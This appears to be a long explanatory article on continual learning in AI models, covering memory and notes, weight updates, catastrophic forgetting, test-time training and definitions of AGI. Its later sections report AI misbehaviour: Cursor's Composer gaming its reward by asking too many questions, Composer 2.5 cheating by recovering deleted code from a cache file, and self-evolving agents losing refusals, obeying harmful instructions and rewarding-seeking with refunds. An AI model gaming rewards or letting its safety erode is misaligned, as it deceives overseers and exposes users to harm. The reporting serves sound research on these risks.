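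Each system works through the tasks with its memory and also with a fresh start every time. The gain from memory is

$$\frac{\text{score with memory}-\text{score without}}{\text{maximum score}-\text{score without}}$$

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has a gain of 25%. The table gives the average gain for two models with different kinds of memory.

| What the system keeps | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
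|---|---|---|
| Full history | 25.4% | 20.1% |
| Notes the model writes and updates | 18.2% | 7.8% |
| Memories that Mem0, a separate program, extracts | – | 20.2% |
| An ACE playbook | – | 8.6% |

The 25.4% gain was the highest of any system, though Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard lists it as 24.1%. Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems. That holds for notes and for ACE, which also cost more than three times as much to run, but Mem0 did as well as the full history. In the database tasks, agents often stuck to early, mistaken beliefs even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

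*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses more realistic work. Professionals wrote 120 sequences of five assignments, and an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. In one sequence, the agent looks for bugs in a chip design, then diagnoses one, adapts the fixes, checks security and writes a notice for customers. With one chance to revise each failed submission, the best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, passed 47.7% of assignments and finished 23.3% of sequences.

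These scores show little about learning. A system with a constant 75% chance of passing any assignment it reached would pass about 46% of assignments and finish 24% of sequences, almost the same as Opus 5. The later assignments have longer checklists, so a steady pass rate might even mean the system improved somewhat. The paper acknowledges that testing this would require running the same system with its memory reset.

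*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, November 2026) did include such a reset. Five agents worked through short series of machine-learning problems, such as forecasting electricity use, with 30 minutes for most of them. One copy of each agent kept its conversation and files from earlier problems, while another started each one without them.

A quarter of the way through the time limit, agents with memory led those without it by an average of 24 points out of 100. By the end, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. Only Sonnet 4.6 still benefited substantially from memory, finishing 7.6 points ahead, while the other four agents finished between 0.9 points worse and 0.4 points better. Memory mainly helped agents reach a first working solution sooner. After accounting for when that solution arrived and how good it was, Qin and colleagues found no remaining advantage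 from memory for any agent.

In a further test, each agent started every problem afresh but could read "insight cards" about earlier experiments. Some agents received cards from the same series and others from an unrelated one. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the unrelated cards improved the final results about as much as the relevant ones. Perhaps those agents benefited more from general advice about running experiments, or from a reminder to be careful, than from any particular lesson.

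The head start would help an engineer with a deadline in ten minutes, but there is little sign here that it lets an agent solve problems the agent couldn't solve before, at least for problems this short.

### Would longer contexts and stronger models fix this?

People who expect notes and long context to be enough can reply that the systems are new and that their faults will shrink as contexts grow, retrieval improves and models get stronger. This argument is more convincing for some faults than for others.

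Lack of space is probably the easiest problem to fix. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) describes how a memory that keeps growing inside the context raises costs, reaches the size limit and makes models perform worse. Its system, GraphMemory, retrieves only the relevant part, so the amount the model reads can stay constant as the memory grows. Reusing stored computations also makes long contexts cheaper, and it cut input costs by 82.6% when Zhang and colleagues ran ACE on GPT-5.1. But a bigger context wouldn't have helped the models that did badly on CL-bench, because everything they needed was already in their context.

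Longer contexts do more to prevent summaries from losing detail. The risk is greatest when a model repeatedly rewrites its whole memory. Zhang and colleagues describe a run of Dynamic Cheatsheet in which the memory had grown to 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next rewrite, the model cut the memory to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had scored without any memory. ACE avoids this by adding or changing a few entries at a time.

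*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found a similar problem with newer models. In one comparison, GPT-5.4 Mini scored 18 with no memory and 23 with AWM's routines, but between 44 and 51 when it could read a log of summarised attempts that had not been rewritten. A system with enough room to keep the originals doesn't have to decide in advance which details will matter. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 also support this, since it did far better with its earlier reasoning than with its notes alone.

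Wrong lessons are harder to get rid of, because a larger memory has room for more of them. Qin and colleagues describe cases where very specific cards kept Sonnet 4.6 using a worse type of forecasting model. A stronger model might notice that a lesson no longer fits, but the stronger models in their study gained less from memory by the end, partly because they did so well without it. Neither their study nor *Continual Learning Bench* included Astra, which might do better.

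Notes may not work with a new model either. *Learning on the Job* (2026) cites research in which a model given another model's memory did worse than with no memory, because the notes contained the first model's habits as well as its knowledge. Since developers release new models every few months, a company with a year of notes might have to test or rewrite them after each upgrade.

These tests don't really cover skills that are hard to put into words, such as playing the saxophone, Patel's example. The agents could already browse websites, write programs and query databases, and mostly lacked local knowledge, such as which prices were in cents. The equivalent for a saxophonist would be a new band's set list, which can be written down. Full records of past attempts preserve details that a summary leaves out, but a beginner saxophonist with a thousand recordings of failed attempts would still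 need to practise.

### Notes, changed weights or both

A fair test of whether notes can replace learning would give several copies of the same model the same series of tasks. One copy would have no memory, another would keep notes, another would have its weights changed by its own attempts, and a further copy could use both methods. The researchers would score each new task before the model learned from it, and keep the amount of computing as similar as possible across copies. At the end, they would retest abilities unrelated to the tasks to see whether any copy had lost them.

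Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, come closest. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, 109 tasks in four environments: bugs in the software library xarray, file management in AppWorld, measurements in a simulated laboratory, and faulty database queries. The model made 16 attempts at each task before it could learn anything from it.

The researchers changed the weights by training a small set of added weights with a form of RL much like Cursor's. For the context method, they used full records of earlier attempts instead of written notes. The table shows success rates for their best way of choosing those records.

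| | Xarray | Files | Laboratory | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Changed weights | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Past attempts in context | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Both | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

Putting past attempts in the context helped far more than changing the weights, which favours Lambert's side. Changing the weights as well added only about two points. Another way of changing the weights, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that has seen extra feedback, did slightly worse on its own than no learning at all.

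Changing the weights did equally well in the database tasks, the longest series, which had 44 tasks compared with 21 or 22 in the others. RL usually needs a lot of experience, so it might do better over hundreds of tasks, when the context would be full. Mirtaheri and colleagues also cite an experiment on following instructions in which changing the weights worked better than in-context learning.

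They found that, with frozen weights, allowing failed attempts in the context helped with the xarray bugs but lowered average success. When the context held only successful attempts, average success was 47.9% or 49.4%, depending on how the system handled a full memory. When it could also hold failed ones, the figures were 46.3% and 43.5%. Overall, a raw record of a failure seems to hurt a model's performance about as often as it helps. ReasoningBank got more out of failures by first turning each one into advice about what to avoid.

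As the model gained experience in the context, it learned its way around each environment and stopped looking things up. This saved time, but the model also began to skip checks that each new task needed. In one run of the database tasks, it submitted an answer without trying any queries in all 16 attempts at the last problem. Adding RL restored much of the checking, and the model still used what it had learned. A written rule to test every query before submitting it might have done the same, but the researchers didn't try one.

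*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) also compares prompts, supervised training and RL on a common test. But according to Mirtaheri and colleagues, the methods in that paper learn from selected data between stages of the test, while those in their own study learn only from the agent's own attempts.

Their main test measures how well the model does in its new environment but not whether it keeps its general abilities, which is the final part of a fair comparison. This omission favours changed weights. If notes turn out to be harmful, the user can delete them and recover the original model exactly. Undoing a bad change to the weights means going back to a saved copy, which also discards everything useful the model has learned since that copy was saved.

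## Can failures change a model's weights without doing damage?

Saving a note about the esbuild bug leaves the model's weights unchanged, but training on the bug changes weights that the model also uses for other work, which can damage unrelated abilities. Training also needs some sign of which changes would help, and there is often none when a model has failed every attempt. Researchers have made progress on both problems, though mostly with small models and on tasks with quick, reliable feedback.

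### How a new lesson damages an old one

*Continual Learning Exam* traces catastrophic forgetting back to research from 1989, which showed that training a network on one thing after another could overwrite what it had learned first. A model with two weights is enough to produce the effect. It multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results:

$$\text{answer}=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$$

Suppose earlier training has set both weights to 1. Given the input (1, 1), the model correctly answers 2. Its developer now wants it to answer 3 to the input (1, 0), but it answers 1. Because the second input is 0, changing $w_2$ can't affect this answer, so training raises $w_1$ to 3. With weights of (3, 1), the model answers the new input correctly, but it now answers 4 to (1, 1) instead of 2.

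With weights of (3, −1), the model would answer both inputs correctly, giving 3 for the new one and 2 for the old one. Training didn't find these weights because the new example contains no information about $w_2$. Rehearsing the old example supplies that information. In the table, the developer alternates between the two examples, each time making the smallest change to the weights that corrects the answer.

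| Step | Weights | Old input (should be 2) | New input (should be 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Train on new | (3, 1) | 4 | 3 |
| Rehearse old | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Train on new | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Rehearse old | (2.5, −0.5) | 2 | 2.5 |
| Train on new | (3, −0.5) | 2.5 | 3 |

Each round halves the remaining error, and the weights approach (3, −1).

Developers of large models do much the same when they mix old training data with new. This works, but Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that the more a model learns, the more old data it has to rehearse. Models also now go through several stages of training, each of which teaches them something worth preserving. A company that starts from somebody else's model, as Cursor did, may not have the original data.

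Another approach is to protect the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. In the two-weight model, that would mean holding $w_1$ at 1, which saves the old answer but makes the new one impossible to learn. Many developers instead leave the original weights alone and train a small set of added ones, a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Transformer compares the added weights to a sticky note in a cookbook, which is fine for adjusting a recipe but a poor way to turn the book into a motorcycle repair guide. The added weights also affect the model's other answers, so LoRA can still cause forgetting.

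### Changing only the weights that a fact needs

The old answer changed because both inputs relied on $w_1$. If each lesson had separate weights, learning one would not affect the others. Lin and colleagues built a model with 1.3 billion weights that comes closer to this. They replaced part of one of its 22 layers with a memory of a million slots, and the model reads only a few of them for each token. When it learns something new, training changes only some of those slots.

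Much depends on which ones. A slot that the model reads while processing a fact about a swimmer may also help it with grammar, and updating every slot that a new fact touched still caused catastrophic forgetting. The researchers therefore gave each slot *i* a score:

$$\text{score}(i)=\frac{\text{reads of slot }i}{\text{reads of all slots}}\times\log\frac{B+1}{b_i+1}$$

The reads are the ones the model makes while processing the new fact. *B* is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison, here 1,000, and $b_i$ is how many of those batches also use the slot. A slot that all 1,000 batches use scores zero, however often the model reads it for the new fact, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. For a slot that only nine batches use, the logarithm is about 4.6. Training then changes only the 500 slots with the highest scores.

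Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, each in several paraphrases. For the same amount of new learning, its score on other general-knowledge questions fell by 89% when training could change every weight, by 71% with LoRA and by 11% with the selected slots. Part of the advantage came from a simpler rule for updating the weights, but the slots still did better when all the methods used the same rule.

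*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to models after pre-training, which matters because few developers would retrain a large model from scratch to get them. Forgetting was again minimal, while ordinary fine-tuning taught the models little and made them much worse at grade-school mathematics.

These experiments are about facts, though, and a note can store a fact well. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and say they would eventually like models to learn from mistakes and feedback. That requires an extra step, because the trivia facts were already written as sentences, whereas after a failed attempt to fix a bug, a person or a system first has to work out the lesson.

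Tworek wants a new architecture, and researchers at Google have proposed two that learn during use, Titans and Nested Learning. According to Transformer, Titans pairs a frozen model with a small memory module that changes its own weights whenever something surprising happens. This at least partly answers Sutton's complaint that nothing surprises a language model. In Nested Learning, some weights change quickly and others slowly, so that new information doesn't immediately disturb what the model already knows. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning probably just makes a model forget a little less. He added that people still have to prepare the data and that nobody has shown such a system collecting its own lessons from new experience. The largest model built with Nested Learning had 1.3 billion weights, a tiny fraction of a leading model's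 size.

### When every attempt fails

Reinforcement learning does start from the model's own attempts, so it seems better suited to failure. In symbols, the group-based scoring that Cursor and others use is

$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}r_j$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt *i*, *G* is the number of attempts and $A_i$ sets the direction and strength of the update. If every reward is 0, every $A_i$ is also 0, and the weights don't change, however many attempts the model made.

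This is common on hard problems. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, a group contains both successes and failures with probability

$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

If a model solves a problem on 10% of its attempts, it has an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 independent attempts. That chance falls to 15% if its success rate is 1%, and to less than 2% if its success rate is 0.1%. The model therefore learns from its attempts less often when the problem is harder.

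Developers get around this by choosing problems the model can sometimes solve and moving on to harder ones as it improves. That is sensible for training, but it doesn't help a user whose model is stuck on a particular bug.

The formula has another weakness, even when some attempts succeed. It gives every token in an attempt the same score. If a 500-token program fails because of one wrong character, the update makes the other 499 tokens less likely too. These errors tend to cancel out because correct tokens also appear in successful programs, but it takes many attempts to isolate the mistake.

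### Turning an error message into a lesson

A failed program usually provides more information than a score of zero. Its error message may show that it divided by zero on line 73 and which input caused this. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) uses such messages to change the model's weights even when no attempt has succeeded.

Their method relies on the fact that a model can often spot its mistake once it has read the error message. The model first attempts the problem without help. It then goes over the same attempt again with the feedback in its context, and the software records how likely each token now looks. The researchers call the model a student in its first role and a teacher in its second, although both have the same or nearly the same weights. The score for the token at position *t* is

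$$A_t=\log\frac{P_\theta(y_t\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{P_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where *x* is the problem, *f* is the feedback and $y_{<t}$ is the attempt up to that point. In one of their examples, a model writes a short function that lists the numbers from 1 to *n*, and the feedback is that it shouldn't include *n*. The mistake comes down to the "+ 1" at the end of the range. Suppose that token had a probability of 80% before the feedback and 10% after it. Its score is log(0.1/0.8), or about −2.1, so training makes it less likely. Tokens that the feedback doesn't affect score about zero, and training leaves them alone.

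Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 131 programming contest problems. They trained it with some of the tests for each problem and used a fuller set for the final score. They also checked abilities that had nothing to do with the training:

| | Contest problems | Precise instructions | Hard requests | Creative writing | Broad knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.9 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 |
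| Group-based RL | 41.2 | 82.2 | 12.0 | 10.8 | 62.3 |
| Copying the teacher's successful answers | 42.7 | 83.7 | 11.2 | 8.9 | 61.9 |
| Learning from feedback | 48.8 | 83.2 | 12.3 | 11.1 | 62.9 |

Learning from feedback gave the best programming results and did slightly less damage overall than the other two methods. It also matched the final score of group-based RL with a quarter as many attempts. Both methods train the model on its own attempts, which earlier research found limits forgetting, probably because such updates stay close to what the model already does.

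Hübotter and colleagues conclude that methods of this kind don't suffer from catastrophic forgetting. That's fair in that nothing collapsed, but the creative writing score fell by about a fifth after training on 131 programming problems. A model that learned on the job would go through many such rounds of training, and the losses might add up, as O'Neill says they do after hundreds of small updates.

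The same experiments also support Tworek's view that training is fragile, because changing one setting was enough to make a stable method unstable. When the teacher's weights changed in step with the student's, the best score was 36.1% and training eventually broke down. Making the teacher change more slowly, or keeping it close to the original model, prevented the breakdown and raised the best score to about 50%.

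The result also depends on what the teacher reads. In a shorter training run, the model reached 39.9% with only the messages from the failed programs as feedback, 42.6% with only its own correct solutions, and 48.3% with both. Adding the failed attempt to both lowered the result to 44.5%. Seeing the attempt seems to have made the teacher more likely to repeat the mistake, as happened when the models that Sinha and colleagues tested had wrong sums in their context.

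Other researchers have had less success. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' comparison, a method of this type did slightly worse than no learning. *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?* (2026) is about a similar failure in a model with 3 billion weights that looks things up while it answers. Small size may partly explain these failures, because Hübotter and colleagues found that a model with 1.5 billion weights learned less this way than from ordinary RL. But Mirtaheri and colleagues' model was slightly larger than Qwen3-8B, so size can't explain everything.

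*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that moving a student towards a more successful teacher can fail to improve the student, even when each update is as careful as possible. It proposes a different training target that guarantees improvement under certain assumptions.

A search agent could get worse by copying a teacher that has more information than it does. Suppose a safe has one of two codes, and the agent can either guess the code or look it up, which always works but takes time. A correct guess scores 1, a wrong guess 0 and looking it up 0.9. A teacher that has already seen the code enters it immediately and scores 1. A student that copies this without having seen the code is right half the time and averages 0.5, so it would have done better to keep looking the code up.

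The teacher can also misread the feedback. *ECOS* (2026) warns that when a model analyses its own failures, errors in the analysis can get into later updates, and that it may have trouble noticing them without reliable outside evidence.

### Training on the problem at hand

Forgetting matters much less if the developer plans to throw the changed weights away. In test-time training, a model's weights change while it works on a particular problem, and the developer can restore the original weights afterwards.

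Hübotter and colleagues tried their method this way on nine programming problems so hard for Qwen3-8B that 64 attempts had less than a 3% chance of producing a solution. They compared it with independent attempts and with a long conversation in which the model could read feedback on its earlier attempts. Within 2,750 attempts, the model found a solution 53.2% of the time when its weights changed, 41.5% with independent attempts and 35.6% in the conversation.

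On one problem, only the method that changed the weights succeeded, after 321 attempts and about 20 updates. At the start, the teacher could not solve most of the hard problems either, even after reading one round of feedback. The model reached solutions through many small corrections, which is quite close to what Tworek means by getting unstuck.

The conversation did worse than simply trying again, which counts against the idea that reading about past failures is always enough. But Qwen3-8B could keep only about 32,000 tokens of feedback, so it dropped the oldest messages after roughly 1,000 attempts. Today's leading models can hold far more text and use it far better. The researchers also left out problems that none of the three methods solved, so the figures overstate how well all three would do on hard problems in general.

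*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) used test-time training to look for new records in mathematics, programming and biology. Its system, TTT-Discover, gives the open model gpt-oss-120b a single problem. The model makes 25,600 attempts in 50 rounds of 512, often starting from one of the better solutions so far. In each round, a program scores the attempts and the system updates a small set of added weights. A run costs about $500.

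Ordinary RL tries to raise the average score, but a record needs only one excellent solution. The system therefore gives each attempt a weight that grows exponentially with its reward:

$$A_i=\frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\frac{1}{G}\sum_j e^{\beta r_j}}-1$$

Suppose four attempts earn rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Scored against the average, they get −1.5, −0.5, +0.5 and +1.5. With the new formula and *β* set to 2, they get about −0.99, −0.94, −0.53 and +2.46. The second-best attempt is above average, but training now makes it less likely and concentrates on the best one. (The full method also limits how far the model can move from its original weights.)

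The table compares the best human results with those of the same model at the same number of attempts, with and without training.

| | Best human | Frozen weights | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50973 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9015 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
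| TriMul program on an H100 chip (microseconds) | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| TriMul program on an A100 chip (microseconds) | 4,531 | 9,220 | 2,198 |

TriMul is a calculation used in predicting the shapes of proteins, and the aim was to make it run as fast as possible. With frozen weights, the model's best program took about four times as long as the best human one on the H100, but when its weights could change, the model wrote a program that was faster than the human one. The model practised only on the H100, yet its program was also the fastest on the A100, so the improvement wasn't limited to one chip.

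In mathematics, the gap was much smaller. On the Erdős problem, even the frozen model beat the previous record of 0.380924, set by AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches with frozen models. On the second inequality, TTT-Discover fell short of AlphaEvolve's 0.9610. It also set no record on two packing puzzles or in another programming competition.

The frozen model made each attempt independently, while TTT-Discover could build on earlier solutions, so the table doesn't show how much of the benefit came from changing the weights and how much from reusing good solutions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested OpenEvolve, a frozen system that reuses its past attempts, and it did worse than TTT-Discover on all three mathematics problems. But its prompts grew so long that many of its answers were cut off.

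TTT-Discover depends on rewards that come in degrees. If one program runs slightly faster than another, the system can favor the faster one long before either sets a record. A bug that is either fixed or not fixed offers no intermediate rewards. When every attempt fails, every reward is 0, so each $A_i$ is still 0 under the new formula. Hübotter and colleagues' method can still learn from these failures if the error messages are informative.

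Updating a large model for every problem takes a lot of compute. Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026) reduce this in *Evolving in Thought Space* by splitting the work between two models. A small model suggests changes of strategy and learns from the results, while a larger frozen model turns each suggestion into a complete solution. They report strong results on four kinds of problem, including TriMul. If the method works on a wider range of problems, the part of a system that learns from failure could be much smaller than the part that writes the solutions.

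None of these systems has to retain what it learns from one problem for the next. Yuksekgonul and colleagues want their model to solve "this very problem rather than generalize to other problems", and a user with a similar problem a week later would normally start again from the original weights. Test-time training can therefore help a model solve a problem it was stuck on without making it a continual learner.

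### Keeping what the model learns

Since the middle of 2026, researchers have also reported gains that last beyond a single problem. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin et al., 2026) presents a system that updates a model while people use it. In real work, an agent usually meets each situation only once, so the system can't compare 16 attempts at the same one. Instead, it saves each experience and trains the model on it repeatedly in the background. On the one task the researchers tested, in which the agent faced an adversary, changing the weights helped more with later situations and caused less forgetting than learning in context. They found that reusing saved experience was critical.

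Mirtaheri and colleagues found the opposite when they compared the two approaches. The tasks differ, and one adversarial task is weak evidence for a general claim. But the results may also differ partly because CLaaS gets more training out of each experience. If so, weight updates did badly in the earlier comparison partly because the model had too few attempts to learn from, and better methods could close some of the gap.

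In November 2026, a team led by Jiajun Fan let a model edit its weights directly. Faisal (2026), in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights*, reports that the researchers gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, its marked answers to mathematics problems and the ability to run itself. The model found a pattern in its internal activity that distinguished the answers it had finished from those that ran out of tokens, and edited its weights to weaken that pattern. On 490 problems it had never seen, it then answered about 32 more correctly, a gain of 6.6 percentage points. A second, independent editing session also produced a significant improvement.

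In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a commentary on the research, Downes (2026) writes that people may come to cite the work as a major turning point. He adds that the team deliberately damaged a model and had it repair itself, and that larger models were better at this.

The edit didn't use the usual training algorithm. The model received marked answers, but it worked out for itself what was wrong and how to fix it. This is perhaps the most direct counterexample to Tworek's claim that models have no good way to update what they know after failing. But the model seems to have fixed a bad habit. A model that stops running out of tokens gets more answers right without learning any new mathematics. The esbuild fault is different because the model would have to add something it didn't know.

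### Who learns at Cursor

The model made the diagnosis in Fan's experiment, but at Cursor, which retrains its coding models on what users do, staff still do most of the diagnosing.

Cursor uses real users because, as Jackson and colleagues explain, developers can simulate a programmer's computer quite faithfully, but not the programmer. The cycle lasts five hours partly so that the model learns almost entirely from its own recent behaviour. Feedback on an older version could push it too far in a direction that had already stopped helping.

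In one episode, Cursor and its model Composer learned different things from the same data, and only what Cursor learned improved the product. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. It learned that asking a clarifying question was safer than making a risky edit. Some such questions are useful, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many, and the model edited less and less. Cursor's staff noticed this in their monitoring, realized the reward was wrong, and changed it.

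The later Composer 2.5 learns from more precise feedback. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of a model that calls a tool that doesn't exist. The model gets an error message and carries on, and one bad call among hundreds hardly affects the final reward. So Cursor inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, checks how the hint changes the model's choice, and trains the model to make the better choice without it. This applies a method close to Hübotter and colleagues' to a single step of a long task, and it means that a commercial product already learns from text as well as scores.

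Cursor decides which behaviour to correct and constructs the hints. The model learns in the sense that the lesson ends up in its weights, so it would use the right tool later without a note to remind it. But most of what people mean by learning from a mistake is recognising the failure, working out its cause and deciding what to do instead, and Cursor does much of that. Cursor also uses AI agents to monitor the training, and they helped its staff catch Composer 2.5 cheating. When asked to rebuild a deleted feature, the model had found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover part of the missing code.

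### Safety tests for a model that keeps changing

Before releasing a model, developers test, among other things, whether it refuses dangerous requests. The results describe the model's weights at the time of testing. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi warns that these safety tests may no longer be valid if the model keeps learning after release. *Learning on the Job* lists a new round of safety testing among the drawbacks of every weight update.

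A company that released a new version every five hours would release about 1,750 a year. If its tests missed a serious fault in only one version in 1,000, the chance of releasing at least one such version within a year would still be about 83%, compared with 0.4% for a company that released four versions a year. Frequent updates would let the company replace a faulty version within hours, but only after somebody noticed the fault.

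Learning can also weaken safety unintentionally. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested several models before and after self-training. In one system, Absolute-Zero, a model invents programming problems and learns by solving them. The researchers trained two models this way for 200 steps, measuring every ten steps how often each responded safely to harmful requests. Safe responses tended to become less frequent as training went on, although the training data contained nothing openly harmful.

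The two-weight model suggests why safety can decline. Refusing a harmful request is an old answer that the AI doesn't rehearse while it practises programming, so training can change it by accident. The Absolute-Zero models started out as basic pre-trained models, which may have had little safety training to lose. But Shao and colleagues also saw safety decline in a larger model that had been an ordinary assistant before it trained on tasks it created itself.

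Their most worrying case is SEAgent, which operates a computer. It looks at its recent failures, finds the steps that caused them and practises those steps, which is much of what Tworek asks for. After this training, it carried out harmful or biased instructions that it had previously refused, and clicked on phishing websites that it had avoided. Learning to finish more tasks may also teach an agent not to stop, which would make it less likely to refuse.

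Shao and colleagues tried to repair one of the Absolute-Zero models with a short round of safety training at the end. The share of safe responses rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. Rehearsing safe behaviour throughout training might work better than restoring it afterwards, as rehearsing the old answer does in the two-weight model, but it would take up some of the training.

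Learning from experience can make an agent less safe even when its model's weights are frozen. When a coding agent built on a frozen model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, saved lessons from its earlier work, the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The share it fully carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. A couple of sentences telling the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions brought refusals back up to 66.9%, a bigger recovery than the safety training achieved.

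A developer can at least test every version of a model that all users share before releasing it. That becomes much harder if each customer's copy learns from its own failures, because there may be thousands of models, each of which keeps changing. The developer would have to test the learning process instead, perhaps by letting a few copies learn for a while and checking how they have changed.

Such a trial would need to last long enough to catch problems that appear late. In another of Shao and colleagues' experiments, a customer service agent that saved its experiences behaved steadily for 50 rounds. Then it granted one unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. By round 60, it had learned that refunds lead to good ratings, and its safety suddenly collapsed.

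## Does AGI require learning after release?

Developers who keep a released model frozen avoid the forgetting, unstable training and gradual loss of safe behaviour that can come with changing its weights. They would have little reason to give that up if a frozen model could do everything people want from AGI. Tworek thinks it can't, but "AGI requires continual learning" could mean any of three things:

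1. Continual learning is part of what "AGI" means.
2. In practice, an AI system needs it to do most of the work that people do.
3. An AI system needs it to transform research or the economy.

Each of these claims can be true without the other two. Suppose frozen models with good notes take over most office work and speed up most of science. If AGI by definition includes lasting learning, these models still aren't AGI, but only the claim about the meaning of "AGI" would be true.

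The claim that models must keep learning after release might instead be true only for jobs. Most jobs may depend on months of learning from colleagues and customers that notes can't replace, while the search for new materials doesn't. Models that stop learning at release could then transform materials science but not run a restaurant. They might even count as AGI under a definition that tests only short, separate tasks.

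The claim about transformation is harder to separate, because a system that did most human work would surely transform the economy. The claim could still be true of research. Written instructions might be enough for most jobs, while great discoveries might require failing at one problem for years and changing how one thinks about it. Frozen models could then do most jobs, and meet a definition of AGI that compares them with ordinary adults, without making any great discoveries.

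In December 2025, Patel wrote that either models would soon learn on the job or AGI wasn't imminent. That follows if AGI means an AI that can do people's jobs and if doing those jobs requires learning on the job. It leaves open whether models that don't learn on the job could solve famous problems in mathematics in the meantime.

### What the definitions require

People have disagreed about the role of learning in AGI for as long as they have used the term. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to Mark Gubrud, whose 1997 description focused on usefulness. He described systems that people could use in almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg independently coined the term in 2001 for a book that described AGI partly as the ability to "learn to solve new problems" that were unknown to the system when it was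 built.

OpenAI's 2018 charter is closer to Gubrud, defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. That definition doesn't mention learning, so whether AGI requires learning depends on how much of that work requires it. OpenAI and Microsoft have also reportedly defined AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, object that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent.

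Burnell and colleagues' paper sets out Google DeepMind's current framework, which divides intelligence into ten faculties, including learning (acquiring knowledge and skills) and memory (keeping them over time). Evaluators would compare a system with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. A system that clearly lagged behind people in even one faculty would lack the generality of human intelligence.

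The framework covers what a system can do, regardless of mechanism. A footnote adds that a truly adaptable system would keep gaining knowledge and skills and retain them. The standard therefore includes lasting learning but doesn't require changes to the model's weights, so a system that keeps good notes might meet it.

Burnell and colleagues also want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools. They admit that this is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. At a minimum, they want the people in the comparison to have the same tools. So if an AI system may keep notes, the people should have notebooks.

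Hendrycks and colleagues set a higher bar, requiring AGI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They adapt tests from research on human intelligence to measure ten abilities, each worth 10% of an "AGI score", and count 100% as AGI. One of the ten is long-term memory storage, which they describe as the capability to continually learn new information. To test this, an evaluator might ask the system to name a person it met yesterday, or to format a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week.

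GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero on memory storage. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so these scores are mainly of historical interest, but Hendrycks and colleagues' official page shows no newer scores.

They are also much more suspicious of workarounds than Google DeepMind's researchers are. They call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses a huge context to make up for missing long-term memory, and they think this fails on work that requires weeks of accumulated context. Yet a system could probably pass several of their tests, such as recalling a grocery list, by keeping a simple file of notes.

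A system with perfect marks for everything except memory storage would score 90%, which sounds very close to AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it would suffer from a form of "amnesia" that severely limited it. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that anyone should call a system generally intelligent if it retains nothing between sessions. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) addresses the problem by rescoring the results with averages that include the geometric mean:

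$$\left(x_1\times x_2\times\cdots\times x_{10}\right)^{1/10}$$

If a system scores 100 in nine areas and zero in one, its ordinary average is 90 but its geometric mean is zero. Using the geometric mean therefore prevents high scores in mathematics from making up for a lack of memory. But it is too sensitive to tiny improvements, since raising the zero to 1 lifts the geometric mean to 63. Whoever chooses the formula still has to decide how much memory matters.

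### An expert that never changes

Imagine a system that does every task as well as a leading human expert but learns nothing lasting from any of them. After it has diagnosed a patient or won a court case, it is exactly as it was on the day of its release. Whether it counts as AGI depends on the definition, and on whether it may read notes about its earlier work:

| Definition of AGI | Without notes | With good notes |
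|---|---|---|
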